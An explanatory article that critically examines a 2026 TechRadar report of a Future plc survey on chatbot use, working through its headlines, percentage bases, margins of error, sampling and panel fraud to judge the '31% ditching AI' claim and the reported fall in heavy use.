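# The 2026 survey behind "31% of people are ditching AI for human interaction"

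## What TechRadar reported and who ran the survey

In 2026, Future plc, a British publisher of magazines and websites, surveyed 1,008 people about AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. TechRadar, a technology news site that Future owns, reported the results on 11 July that year in an article by David Nield, a freelance journalist who had already written about an earlier round of the research.

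The article has two headlines. The one on the page concerns a fall in heavy use since 2025. The one that appears when somebody shares the link has 31% of people "now ditching AI for real 'human interaction'". Behind them lie two questions, one about how often people use chatbots and one about why they avoid AI. On the first, Nield (2026), in *Has the AI novelty worn off?*, gave these shares:

| How often respondents use AI chatbots | Share | Roughly how many of the 1,008 |
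|---|---|---|
| Several times a day | 14% | 140 |
| Daily or almost daily | 17% | 170 |
| Weekly | 21% | 210 |
| A few times a month | 11% | 110 |
| Less often | 8% | 80 |
| Never | 30% | 300 |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The top two rows, which cover people who use a chatbot every day or nearly every day, total 31%, and this matches the headline figure only by coincidence. About as many people never use a chatbot. The median respondent uses one weekly.

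For the second question, Future offered eleven reasons for avoiding AI. A preference for human interaction was chosen by 31% of respondents, or about 310 people. The list also included worries about privacy and about becoming too dependent on AI, both of which TechRadar mentioned in the article's summary line. Future first offered the human-interaction answer in 2026, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 31%.

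### The earlier rounds

Future has been asking consumers about AI since February 2024. Pollsters call each round of a repeated survey a wave. For example, the *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from the American research organisation NORC compares three waves of a question about using AI at work. The share answering "never" fell from 58% in April 2025 to 49% in August and 45% in November. Such a comparison is valid only if the question, the answer options and the kind of people answering stay the same.

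An early study in Future's series, "Demystifying AI", dates from June 2024 and dealt mostly with shopping. Respondents ranked AI last among their reasons for buying or rejecting new technology, yet 53% thought an "AI-enabled" label would make them more likely to buy, according to TechRadar's *Survey shows AI is the last thing considered before a purchase*. Future planned then to survey the same respondents regularly. It is unknown whether any of them were among the 1,008 people surveyed in 2026.

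The next round to get wide coverage took place in December 2024, with 510 people in the United States and 518 in the United Kingdom. Among them, 51% of the Americans and 45% of the British used AI. Future's websites published several articles based on this round in early 2025. Tom's Guide's *New study reveals people are ditching Google for the likes of ChatGPT* led with the 27% of Americans who were using chatbots instead of a search engine. Nield wrote another for TechRadar, *These are the 12 most popular AI tools right now*, in which ChatGPT came first with 39% of the American respondents and 35% of the British.

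Two details in Nield's earlier article matter for the 2026 survey. He described the respondents as "tech consumers", which could mean ordinary buyers of phones and laptops or people with a special interest in technology, who would not represent the public well. He also noted that Future had changed the list of answers between its two rounds in 2024. The first list left out the chatbot Claude and the marketing tool Jasper, so nobody could work out how much their use had grown, and the same problem affects the human-interaction answer.

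Future plc's *The AI Tipping Point* followed in September 2025. It found that 55% of American consumers said they used AI regularly, while 91% reported frequent use of things that run on AI, such as social media feeds, navigation apps and face recognition. It also found that 43% of American respondents had taken up generative AI (which writes text or makes pictures) within the previous six months. TechRadar's *A third of people say they're now using generative AI daily* reported from the same research that 34% of respondents in the United States and 40% in the United Kingdom used generative AI daily or several times a day.

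The Indian trade publication Storyboard18, in *Google's search dominance challenged as 55% turn to AI for answers* (2025), gave the 2025 report another name, "Future AI Sentiment Wave 3". The number 3 is puzzling because there were already four dates before 2025. Tracking began in February 2024, the shopping study followed in June, and TechRadar mentioned a round about three months before the one in December. Perhaps Future counts only some of these studies as waves of one series. Without a published list, readers have to trust that Future compared similar studies when it uses a phrase like "since last year".

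### Two ways for a percentage to mislead

TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, an article about manners, also drew on the December 2024 round and is a useful guide to reading the rest of the series.

TechRadar reported that 12% of respondents are polite to AI in case of a robot uprising, but that figure is the share of AI users, and the share of all respondents is about half that. In the United States, 67% of AI users were polite to AI, and 18% of those polite users gave the uprising as their reason, which comes to 12% of AI users. Only about half of the American respondents used AI at all, so the share of all American respondents is roughly 6%. The British figures are similar.

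The reported changes over time are also ambiguous. TechRadar reported that 71% of British AI users were polite, "an increase of 11%" on the previous round three months before. The earlier figure was 60% if this means 11 percentage points, or 64% if it means a relative rise, that is, 11% of the earlier figure. In its own September 2025 release, Future likewise said that the share of Americans who felt that AI was improving their everyday lives had "jumped +9%" since February, without giving a starting figure that would show which kind of change it meant.

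The two slips are a reason to check the base and the starting value before repeating a number from this series. They don't prove anything about the 2026 article, which had a different subject and some different answer options.

### What Future sells

Future started in 1985 and owns magazines and websites such as *Country Life*, *Marie Claire* and *PC Gamer*, along with the price comparison service Go.Compare. Its income comes broadly from advertising, magazine subscriptions and affiliate sales, according to interactive investor's *ii view*. In affiliate sales, Future earns a commission when a reader follows a link from an article to a shop such as Amazon and buys something there. Future plc's *2026 Half Year Results* (2026) reports revenue of £349.1 million in the six months to 31 March 2026, 8% less than a year earlier.

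Much of this business depends on people visiting web pages, and fewer have been doing so. Future plc's *Future Announces Half Year Results* (2026) says that a dip in visits hurt programmatic advertising, which software buys and places automatically. Advertising that Future sells directly to brands grew by 8% and became twice as large as programmatic. PPC Land's *Future plc's Google problem* reported that the company attributed its smaller audiences to disruption in online search. Somebody who asks a chatbot which television to buy may never open a buying guide, so a survey about who uses chatbots, and for what, is directly relevant to Future's income.

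Future also has a commercial interest in people valuing human-made content. Its chief executive, Kevin Li Ying, told investors in May 2026 that the company's "human-originated" content mattered more than ever in the age of AI, as reported in Hargreaves Lansdown's *Future reaffirms outlook despite challenging first half*. The 2025 report made a similar case to marketers, technology leaders and brands. It said that 83% of consumers check AI's answers against other sources, and recommended partnerships with "credible, expert-led publishers", a group in which Future would include itself. Using research this way was not unusual for the company. An earlier study, in Future plc's *Future Research* (2024), explained to advertisers why the readers of specialist media are worth reaching.

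A finding that people want humans rather than AI suits Future commercially. The 2025 finding that AI was everywhere suited it too, because it gave advertisers a reason to seek advice. This commercial interest makes the survey's method worth knowing, though it isn't evidence that anybody miscounted. Little public information about the method is available. In 2025, a press release linked to a full report, but Future does not appear to have published a report for 2026, so the available account of that survey is Nield's article.

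### What the article leaves out

Nield gives the number of respondents and the results. He does not say which countries the respondents live in, when they answered, how Future found them, whether it weighted the answers, or exactly what it asked.

The survey probably covered the United States and the United Kingdom again, but this is a guess based on its sample size of 1,008, which is close to the 1,028 of December 2024. The two countries' results have differed in every round, so a combined figure depends on the share of respondents from each.

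How the pollster recruits people matters more. For a probability panel, the pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly everybody, and so knows the chance of each being picked. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) used this type of panel. An opt-in panel is made up of people who signed up to take surveys online, so no one can calculate their chance of ending up in the sample. Most commercial polls use opt-in panels, and some firms say so. Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*, a survey of 2,000 people, notes that the firm draws on a "non-probability frame".

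Pollsters try to correct an opt-in sample after the interviews. They may weight it, counting answers from under-represented groups more and those from over-represented groups less, or they may discard some interviews until the rest resemble the population. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* describes a May 2026 survey for which the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 American internet users and matched them down to 4,031 on gender, age, race and education. These methods adjust for the traits the pollster chooses, which seldom include ease with technology. People who fill in online questionnaires for fun or small rewards may well be more comfortable with technology than their neighbours of the same age and schooling, which could skew a survey about chatbots.

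It is unclear how Future recruited its 1,008 respondents, but the company has described its method for an earlier survey. For *Christmas & Sales 2024* (2024), Future recruited 991 people in the United Kingdom through its own research platform, The Lens, and matched the sample to the country by age, gender, income and region. About half had recently had some contact with a Future brand. Nothing public confirms that Future used The Lens for the AI survey, but if it did, the sample may be decent on those traits. Nield compares readers with non-readers, so Future at least recorded which respondents were readers.

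The missing method also affects the margin of error, the range around a figure that chance in sampling alone would explain, usually at 95% confidence. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people it is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* at 0.31 and *n* at 1,008, the formula gives a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, which would put the true share between about 28% and 34%. If half the respondents were American and half British, the margin for either country alone would be about 4 points. The margin is largest when *p* is 0.5, and pollsters often quote that maximum for a whole survey. Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report* (2026), for example, gives ±2.2% for 2,010 Australian adults. But the formula assumes random selection. For an opt-in sample, it accounts for chance variation but not for error that comes from who signed up, so 2.9 points is best treated as a minimum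 for Future's figure.

Pew Research Center's surveys show why a report should include the question wording. Before 2026, Pew asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had ever used one "like ChatGPT, Gemini, or Copilot". Pew notes in a footnote that the question has since changed, so a reader who sees a jump between 2025 and 2026 can tell that the new wording may have caused part of it, but nobody can check the Future survey in this way.

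Disclosing these details takes little space. Dentsu's *Growing on Us* (2026), a survey from an advertising group with its own commercial interests, states in a few lines that it surveyed 1,000 American adults from the online panel Toluna on 6 February 2026 and weighted the results by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity. Only weeks before Nield's article appeared, RAi UK, a British research programme on responsible AI, ran a survey with King's College London on people who limit or reject AI. Its summary gives the pollster (Deltapoll), the sample size (2,055 UK adults) and the four days in June when they answered.

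## How an answer about reasons became "31% are ditching AI"

Future gave respondents a list of reasons for avoiding AI and let them pick more than one. Worries about privacy came first at 32%, a preference for human interaction came second at 31%, and 29% said they were happy without AI, according to Nield. The other eight answers averaged about 17%.

People who ticked "human interaction" gave a reason, but we can't tell from that what they actually did. They might have deleted ChatGPT the week before, or never opened it. They might use a chatbot every day at work and still want a human on the phone when a bank card stops working. The headline on shared links describes all of them as people who "are now ditching AI", but those who never used AI can't ditch it, and neither of the two questions in Nield's article is about giving it up.

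The word "now" and the headline's opening words, "Rise of the AI refuseniks", also imply growth, which the survey can't show because the human-interaction answer was new in 2026. Its share might have been 20% or 40% a year earlier. Some people may also have ticked the new option instead of an older one, since the share who were happy without AI fell by 18%, from about 35% to 29%. A list can also prompt people to tick reasons that few would bring up themselves, as in *Taking no seriously*, a blog post by the AI company Inflection AI.

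The share of people who never use chatbots is a rough way to check the "ditching" claim. It rose by about six percentage points, from about 24% in 2025 (implied by Nield's figures) to 30% in 2026. This is a net change, so more people may have stopped while others started. But even if all the extra non-users had left for human company, they would be about 6% of respondents, far less than 31%.

Tom's Guide, one of Future's websites, had already run a headline about people "ditching Google". That headline was at least based on a question about behaviour, but it was still too strong. In September 2025 Future plc reported that 45% of consumers double-checked results with a traditional search engine, so many people were using both AI and traditional search.

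### Two headlines and two 31s

TechRadar gave the article two headlines. The one on the page, which it also supplied to Apple News, was "Heavy daily usage has plummeted 31% in the past year". The line about refuseniks was in the page's code, in a tag called "og:title", which outside services such as Facebook use as the title of a link preview. So the claim people saw first depended on where they came across the article. Nield may not have written either headline, as editors often do that job.

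The 31% in the page's own title is a relative drop in the share of respondents who use chatbots several times a day. That share was 14% in 2026, so it was about 20% the year before. The difference is about six percentage points, or about 60 people in a sample of 1,008. The 31% in the sharing headline is a share of answers, or about 310 people if everyone in the sample answered the question.

The two numbers match by coincidence. If heavy use had fallen from 20% to 15%, the drop in the first headline would have been 25%, and the share who preferred human interaction would still have been 31%. But a reader who sees both headlines could easily combine them and conclude that 31% of heavy users have quit AI for human company, which Future did not report.

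### Who answered the question about reasons

It matters a great deal whether Future asked all 1,008 people why they avoid AI or only some of them. Nield attributes the answers to "survey participants", which most naturally means everyone. But a writer working from a chart can easily miss a small note about who answered, and TechRadar had already lost track of which respondents a figure covered in its article on politeness to AI.

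The eleven percentages add up to 228%, so the average person who answered gave 2.28 reasons. If the percentages are shares of the whole sample, respondents ticked about 2,300 boxes in total.

Either chatbot users ticked reasons too, or the percentages are shares of a group smaller than the full sample. If the percentages were shares of the full sample and only the 30% who never use chatbots had ticked reasons, no reason could have exceeded about 30%, but privacy reached 32%. Those 300 or so people would also have had to tick an average of about 7.6 of the 11 reasons, which is hard to believe.

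Both are plausible. Chatbot users do have misgivings about AI. Ipsos' *What the UK thinks about AI*, for example, lists a lack of trust (38%) and worries about privacy and data security (32%) as barriers for British adults "when using or considering" generative AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI*, which covers the same survey, reports that 26% of people who use AI weekly saw it as a risk to society. People may also avoid AI only for certain purposes. Someone might ask ChatGPT for recipes but refuse to discuss their health with it.

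But an average of 2.28 reasons per person would also be ordinary for a group made up only of non-users. The American polling firm Verasight asked 517 people who did not use AI products for their main reasons. The shares in its *"I don't need it" is the top reason Americans skip AI* add up to about 192%, or 1.9 reasons per person. Asking for "main" reasons and offering a shorter list would both tend to lower that total.

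The figures for "happy without AI" are another sign that only some respondents may have been asked the question. About 35% chose that answer in 2025, when only about 24% of respondents never used a chatbot. If everyone answered the question, at least 11% used chatbots and also said they were happy without AI. That could be true of people who had tried one a few times and didn't much care for it. It is odder that the share choosing this answer fell while the share of non-users rose, since non-users are presumably the most likely to choose it. Both results would make sense if only some respondents were asked, though new answer options could also explain the second.

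Nield's wording suggests that the whole sample answered the question, but the pattern of answers slightly suggests a smaller group. Future could settle this by stating who answered in one line under the chart. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) explicitly presents its list of reasons as the answers of people who don't use chatbots.

The table shows what the 31% would mean for four possible bases. The middle two are hypothetical, but a pollster could reasonably ask only people who use chatbots little or not at all.

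| Who answered the question | Number of people | Number choosing human interaction | As a share of all 1,008 | Margin of error on the 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,008 | 310 | 31% | 2.9 points |
| Everyone except daily or near-daily users | 700 | 220 | 22% | 3.4 points |
| People who use chatbots less than a few times a month, or never | 380 | 120 | 12% | 4.7 points |
| People who never use chatbots | 300 | 90 | 9% | 5.2 points |

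### If everyone answered

If the 31% is a share of the whole sample, many of the people who preferred human interaction must have been chatbot users. Even if practically every non-user had ticked that answer, they would have made up only 30% of the sample.

How many of the 31% use chatbots depends on how strongly a preference for human interaction is correlated with not using them. If the two are unrelated, users and non-users would have ticked the answer at the same rate. Users make up about 70% of the sample, so they would account for about 22 of the 31 percentage points, and non-users for the other 9.

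It is more likely that non-users chose it more often. In the British survey, non-users were about twice as likely as weekly users to see AI as a risk to society (56% against 26%). Suppose the same ratio held for human interaction in Future's survey. If *x* is the share of users who ticked it, then

0.7*x* + 0.3 × 2*x* = 0.31

which makes *x* about 24%. Around 24% of users and 48% of non-users would have chosen human interaction, and users would still account for about 17 of the 31 points. The ratio is borrowed from a different question in a different survey, so this is only an illustration. But non-users would have to be well over twice as likely to choose the answer before they made up most of the 31%.

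This is awkward for the headline, because a person who uses a chatbot every week hasn't ditched AI in any ordinary sense.

The headline is also misleading if only non-users answered the question. In that case, the 31% who preferred human interaction make up about 9% of the sample. They do avoid chatbots, but there are far fewer of them than the headline implies, and some may never have used a chatbot.

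### First and second place

Privacy beat human interaction by one percentage point, or about ten people if the whole sample answered. Chance could easily have produced that gap. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, but the margin on the gap between them also depends on how many people ticked both answers. For two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ from the same *n* people, of whom a share *p*₁₂ ticked both, it is

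1.96 × √((*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 2*p*₁₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²) / *n*)

Nield does not report how many people ticked both human interaction and privacy. If the two answers were unrelated, about 10% of people would have ticked both, and the margin of error on the gap between them would be about 4 points. A larger overlap would shrink the margin, but it would fall to one point only if nearly everybody who ticked human interaction had also ticked privacy. Being happy without AI, at 29%, is also effectively tied with the other two.

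Even these margins are probably too small. Verasight reports a margin of ±5.3 points for its 517 people, while the simple formula gives 4.3 at most. Verasight's margin is presumably larger because weighting the answers adds uncertainty. The same adjustment would raise the margin on Future's 31% from 2.9 points to about 3.6.

### What the 31% supports

The strongest accurate version of the claim is that about three in ten of the people who answered Future's question about why they avoid AI gave a preference for human interaction as one of their reasons. This is true for every base in the table. The result is also substantial, because a reason Future had not offered before tied with privacy for first place.

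"Ditching" can be read more generously. In casual English, to ditch one thing for another can mean passing it over on a particular occasion. In this sense, a person who closes a company's chatbot and phones the helpline is ditching AI for human interaction, though they may still use ChatGPT that evening. The headline writer may also have been thinking of the large group, 30%, who never use chatbots. "Refuseniks" is a fair if teasing name for those among them who stay away on principle.

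The 30% who never used chatbots and the 31% who gave human interaction as a reason need not be the same people. If only non-users answered the question, or if everyone answered and the preference was unrelated to use, about 9% of the sample fits both descriptions, since 31% of 30% is 9.3%. In the illustration where non-users were twice as likely to choose the answer, the overlap is about 14%. So roughly one respondent in ten fits the headline's description best, and Nield does not report how many of them had used AI before.

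### What readers take from a headline

Anyone who opens the article can correct the headline, since Nield presents the 31% as an answer about reasons. However, *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) found, in more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links from 2017 to 2020, that people shared about 75% of forwarded links without clicking on them. This was more common with extreme political content and content that matched the sharer's own politics, so the rate for a story about chatbots may be lower. Still, many sharers will have seen no more of the article than the title in the link preview.

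Figures for how many people read past a headline are less reliable. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* (Wasike, 2026) cites the same source for two different claims, that 40% of news readers rarely go beyond the headline and that only 40% do go beyond it, which would mean 60% stop there. Wasike also notes that research on the effects of clickbait has had mixed results.

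A misleading headline can affect even people who read the whole article. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, tested headlines that stress a secondary point of an article instead of its main one. TechRadar's sharing headline is similar because it takes one answer from an article whose own title is about heavy use. In the study, readers of factual articles remembered details that fitted the headline better than those that didn't. For example, a headline about a decline in burglary rates made the opposite trend in the text harder to recall. But readers still drew sound conclusions, apparently because they noticed the mismatch and allowed for it, according to a New Yorker passage quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014).

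Exaggeration has had a similar effect. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* describes an experiment with 629 American adults, based on a magazine story titled "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer". The underlying research had found only a modest increase in risk. Participants saw that headline, an accurate one or one phrased as a question, either alone or with the full article. They then answered three questions on recognising facts from the article and three on applying those facts to a new case.

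With the accurate headline, people who read the article got an average of 0.73 more of the three recognition questions right than people who saw only the headline, but with the exaggerated headline, reading the article made almost no difference (0.01). Reading the article improved people's ability to apply the facts with either headline. The effect on recognition was small overall, and 77% of participants were women, so the exact figures may not carry over to other readers and subjects.

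Neither experiment used a story about a survey. If the pattern holds for such stories, people who read Nield's article after the "refuseniks" headline could probably work out that preferring humans is different from giving up AI, but they would be less likely to remember that the 31% came from a question about reasons.

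## Whether heavy chatbot use fell among Future's respondents

The headline on TechRadar's own page, that heavy daily use "plummeted 31%", describes behaviour, so it bears more directly on whether people are giving up AI than the answers about human interaction do. Nield gives the 2026 shares and the percentage changes, from which the 2025 shares have to be calculated.

### Working out the 2025 figures

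If the changes are relative, a fall of 31% left 69% of the earlier share of heavy users, and a rise of 24% took non-users to 124% of their earlier share:

Several times a day in 2025: 14% / 0.69 ≈ 20%

Never in 2025: 30% / 1.24 ≈ 24%

Allowing for rounding in the published numbers, heavy use in 2025 was between 19.4% and 21.2%, and non-use between 23.7% and 24.7%.

These results fit the daily-use figures TechRadar reported in 2025, which were 34% in the United States and 40% in the United Kingdom. The average is 37% if the two samples were the same size. Subtracting the 20% who were heavy users leaves 17% for "daily or almost daily", the same share as in 2026.

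| How often respondents use chatbots | 2025 (reconstructed) | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Several times a day | 20% | 14% |
| Daily or almost daily | 17% | 17% |
| Weekly or less often | 39% | 40% |
| Never | 24% | 30% |

The top and bottom groups changed while the middle stayed almost the same. This could have happened without heavy users giving up chatbots altogether, if many people each moved down a step, from several times a day to daily, from daily to weekly, and from occasional use to none. The 2026 sample could also have included fewer enthusiasts.

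The changes can't be in percentage points. A fall of 31 points would put heavy use in 2025 at 45%, more than the 34% and 40% that Future gave for all daily use in the two countries. A rise of 24 points would mean that only 6% of people were non-users in 2025, although about half of Future's respondents had not used AI in December 2024. Nield also used relative changes in an earlier TechRadar article on this series, which reported that Google's Gemini had grown by 97% and that 22.5% of respondents used it. That growth must be relative, from about 11%, because a rise of 97 points would mean Gemini started below zero.

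### Could chance explain the changes?

Two random samples of the same population rarely give exactly the same result, even if nobody's habits change. The usual test is to calculate *z*, which is the gap between two shares divided by the gap that chance would typically produce. A *z* above 1.96 would occur less than 5% of the time if nothing had changed. For shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ from separate samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people,

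*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

The share of heavy users fell from 0.203 to 0.14, a gap of 0.063. With 1,008 people in each wave, the standard error of that gap is about 0.0167, so *z* is about 3.8. For non-users, the gap is 0.058 and the standard error is 0.0198, so *z* is about 2.9. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the first about once in 6,000 pairs of samples, and one at least as large as the second about once in 300.

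Neither TechRadar's article nor Future plc's press release gives the size of the 2025 wave, so its size is an assumption. About 1,000 is a reasonable guess because TechRadar reported 1,028 respondents for December 2024.

Weighting also matters because it makes the result depend more on fewer people. If weighting doubled the variance, *z* would shrink by a factor of √2. The table shows this case and the same case with a smaller sample in 2025.

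| Change since 2025 | *z* with simple random sampling | *z* if weighting doubles the variance | *z* if, in addition, only 500 people answered in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several times a day, down 6.3 points | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Never, up 5.8 points | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Doubling the variance is a pessimistic assumption for an ordinary survey. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) reported a margin of error of 3.5 points for 1,005 people from a probability panel. The simple formula gives 3.1, so the variance was only about 30% larger. *UK Compass*, a survey of British attitudes to AI, did have roughly double the variance, with a margin of 2.7 points for 2,774 respondents where the simple formula gives 1.9. The pollsters had interviewed extra people from some ethnic groups and marginal constituencies, so the results needed heavier weighting.

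Another reason for caution is that Nield compared nine of the 2026 figures with those from 2025, and the headline used the largest change. If nothing had changed and the nine comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one passing the 1.96 threshold would be 37%. A strict correction for nine comparisons raises the threshold to about 2.8. Both changes pass this higher threshold under simple random sampling, but neither does if weighting doubles the variance.

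On the other hand, the test may be too cautious if Future surveyed the same people both times, as it had planned to in 2024, according to TechRadar. People's habits in one year are a good guide to their habits in the next, so the gap between the two surveys would vary less by chance. If the correlation between the two sets of answers were 0.5, the variance of the gap would halve and *z* for heavy use would rise to about 5.3.

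Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall in heavy use, though it is somewhat more likely to explain the rise in non-users. But a high *z* doesn't show that anybody's habits changed, because the two samples may have contained different kinds of people.

### A change in who answered

Nield reports that 21% of people who read Future's publications use chatbots several times a day, and that readers' use is about double that of non-readers. That suggests a figure of about 10.5% for non-readers. Suppose that readers made up 60% of the sample in 2025 and 33% in 2026, and that neither group changed its habits at all:

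2025: 0.60 × 21% + 0.40 × 10.5% = 16.8%

2026: 0.33 × 21% + 0.67 × 10.5% = 14.0%

Heavy use would appear to fall by 2.8 points, or 17% in relative terms.

The 60% is invented, but the 33% is the proportion of readers in the sample that would produce the 14% Nield reported. It is approximate because "about double" is imprecise. More than 42% of readers use AI every day. If that were also exactly double the figure for non-readers, readers would have to make up nearly half the sample to produce the 31% who use a chatbot daily or almost daily. Readers probably made up between a third and a half of the 2026 sample.

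A change in readership alone could hardly explain the whole fall. To bring the figure from 20.3% down to 14%, readers would have to have made up about 93% of the 2025 sample, which could only have happened if Future had recruited almost entirely from its own audience that year and then stopped. But a smaller shift would still matter. In the example, it leaves 3.5 points of the fall unexplained, with a *z* of about 2.1, or 1.5 if weighting doubles the variance. Chance could produce a gap of that size fairly easily.

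Age could have a larger effect than readership. According to TechRadar, people aged 18 to 40 made up 70% of daily users in the British sample in 2025. If they were 40% of that sample, 70% of that age group used AI daily, compared with 20% of older people. Reducing their share of the sample from 40% to 30% would cut daily use from 40% to 35%, even if nobody's behaviour changed. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, which covers several countries, also found a large difference by age, with 59% of 18- to 24-year-olds having used generative AI in the past week, against 20% of people aged 55 and over.

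Pollsters usually control for age, and Future did so in its 2024 Christmas survey. A large shift in respondents' ages is therefore less likely than a shift in something pollsters rarely measure, such as enthusiasm for gadgets.

A change in the mix of countries could also account for part of the fall. If Future surveyed equal numbers of Americans and Britons in 2025 but only Americans in 2026, daily use would drop from 37% to 34% even if neither country had changed. Adding a third country with lower use could have a larger effect. The ranking of the two countries also changed between earlier rounds. In December 2024, TechRadar reported that more Americans than Britons used AI, but by 2025 more Britons used it daily. More Britons also used chatbots instead of search engines for some tasks, Storyboard18 reported, at 62% against 55% of Americans. British people may have taken up AI faster, but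 differences between the samples in each round would produce the same pattern.

### Changed questions, built-in AI and lost novelty

The share of non-users in Future's surveys fell from about 52% in December 2024 to about 24% in 2025, then rose to 30% in 2026. The size of the first drop suggests Future may not have asked the same question each time. TechRadar described the December 2024 figure as people who "use AI" and the 2025 figures as use of "generative AI", while Nield refers to both chatbots and generative AI when describing the 2026 answers.

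These terms can produce different answers. If Future asked about generative AI in 2025 and chatbots in 2026, someone who makes pictures with an AI tool every day but never uses a chatbot would have moved from one end of the scale to the other without changing their habits.

Still, new users could account for the 28-point drop in non-users before 2025, so the drop doesn't prove that the question changed. TechRadar reported that over 40% of the people using generative AI in 2025 had started within the previous six months. Users made up about 76% of respondents that year, so new users would have been at least 30% of the sample.

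AI built into other products could have reduced chatbot use as well. Deloitte, a consulting firm, found that 69% of generative AI users also use it inside familiar services such as search engines, social platforms and office software. A person who used to open ChatGPT several times a day to look things up may now read the AI summary above the search results instead. They would report using chatbots less, even if they used AI as much as before. Future plc pointed out in its 2025 report that people often don't count such features as AI. Nield also mentions the growing amount of AI in apps as a possible influence. This would explain the fall in heavy use better than the rise in non-users, since a regular user would have to stop opening chatbots completely to answer "never".

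TechRadar's headline suggests that the novelty has worn off. This is plausible, given how many new users there were in 2025. People often play with a new tool for a few weeks, find the two or three things it is useful for, and then use it less, and some might stop using it.

However, other surveys found AI use rising, which is not what we would expect if people in general had lost interest. Laughlin (2026), in *AI Trust Report 2026*, written for the polling company Morning Consult, reports that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then softened, but that the share of people who said they used AI kept rising. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though it changed its question in between. Heavy use could still have fallen while more people used AI occasionally, but a rise in non-users is much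 harder to reconcile with these results.

Nield suggests that the rise shows people "taking against the very idea of AI" or finding it useless. But in the same survey, the share who gave philosophical opposition to AI as a reason fell from about 13% to 10%, and the share who doubted that it was helpful fell from about 18% to 14%. The new answer options may account for some of these declines, but there is no sign here of growing hostility.

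### False answers in online panels

Everything so far assumes that the respondents were real people answering honestly. Some respondents in opt-in panels aren't, and their answers have produced at least one false trend in a well-known survey.

The Bible Society, a Christian charity, reported in 2025 that monthly church attendance in England and Wales had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024, with a particularly large increase among young adults. Both figures came from opt-in YouGov surveys. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* compared them with the British Social Attitudes survey, which selects people at random. In that survey, the share of adults who were churchgoing Christians fell from 12% to 9% over the same period.

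YouGov checked its data when the report first attracted attention and found nothing wrong. It later checked again with better tools and found enough fraudulent respondents to make "a few points difference" to the main result. The Bible Society withdrew the report in March 2026. According to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, the Bible Society maintained that the fraud did not make all the findings wrong, but that the survey could not be used to support them.

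The changes in Future's survey were also roughly a few points. But the church survey was unusually vulnerable to fraud because YouGov had set targets for young people from particular ethnic groups. They are hard to recruit, and fraudsters often pretend to be in these groups because they expect more surveys and rewards. Future's survey was probably simpler.

The effect of false respondents on a survey depends on how they choose their answers. If they had picked at random among Future's six answers on frequency, about 17% would have chosen "several times a day". That is so close to the 14% in 2026 that even a large number of them would hardly have changed the result. But careless respondents often favour one type of answer. Pew notes that young people in opt-in samples are much more likely to answer "yes" regardless of the truth. In one of its tests, 12% of them claimed to have a licence to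 operate a nuclear submarine.

Suppose, then, that false respondents in 2025 all claimed to use chatbots several times a day, that a better filter removed them in 2026, and that real people's habits stayed the same. If *b* is their share of the 2025 sample,

14% + *b* × (100% − 14%) = 20.3%

which makes *b* about 7%. So about 70 false respondents could have produced the whole fall in heavy use. Removing them would raise the share of non-users by only about 2 points, however, so something else would have to explain most of that increase. And it is unlikely that every one of them would have chosen the same answer.

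AI has made fake answers easier to produce, but there is little evidence that fully automated respondents are common yet. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses contained text that a machine had probably written, but about 16% of the 400 in the remaining sample did. Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, funded the research and made the detection tool, so it had an interest in a reassuring result. The variation between suppliers still matters, because a company that changes supplier between two survey waves could also change the number of false answers.

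More often, real people get help from AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave a survey about drones to 250 people in the summer of 2025 and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They estimated that fewer than 10% of respondents on Prolific had used AI to write at least one answer, compared with over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each group had only about 50 people, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm the suspected AI use.

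Other estimates for Prolific vary. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. That is best read as an upper limit on AI use, since people also copy text for other reasons. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 73% of Prolific respondents said in June 2026 that they did not use AI in their survey work, and the rest said they used it for small language corrections. Some may have used it more than they admitted.

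Most of this research concerns written answers, but the results Nield reports come from multiple-choice questions, which respondents don't need ChatGPT to answer. The likelier problem for Future is people who rush or lie about who they are. Drawing on two studies, the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* similarly attributes most bad data to poor methods and to fraudulent users from countries where English is not the main language.

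AI assistance could still affect a survey about AI, because people who use a chatbot to complete paid surveys are heavy chatbot users and can honestly say so. A panel with many of them would overstate heavy use in the population. If stricter checks then removed these people, heavy use would appear to fall. Nobody has shown that this happened in Future's survey.

### How far to trust the fall

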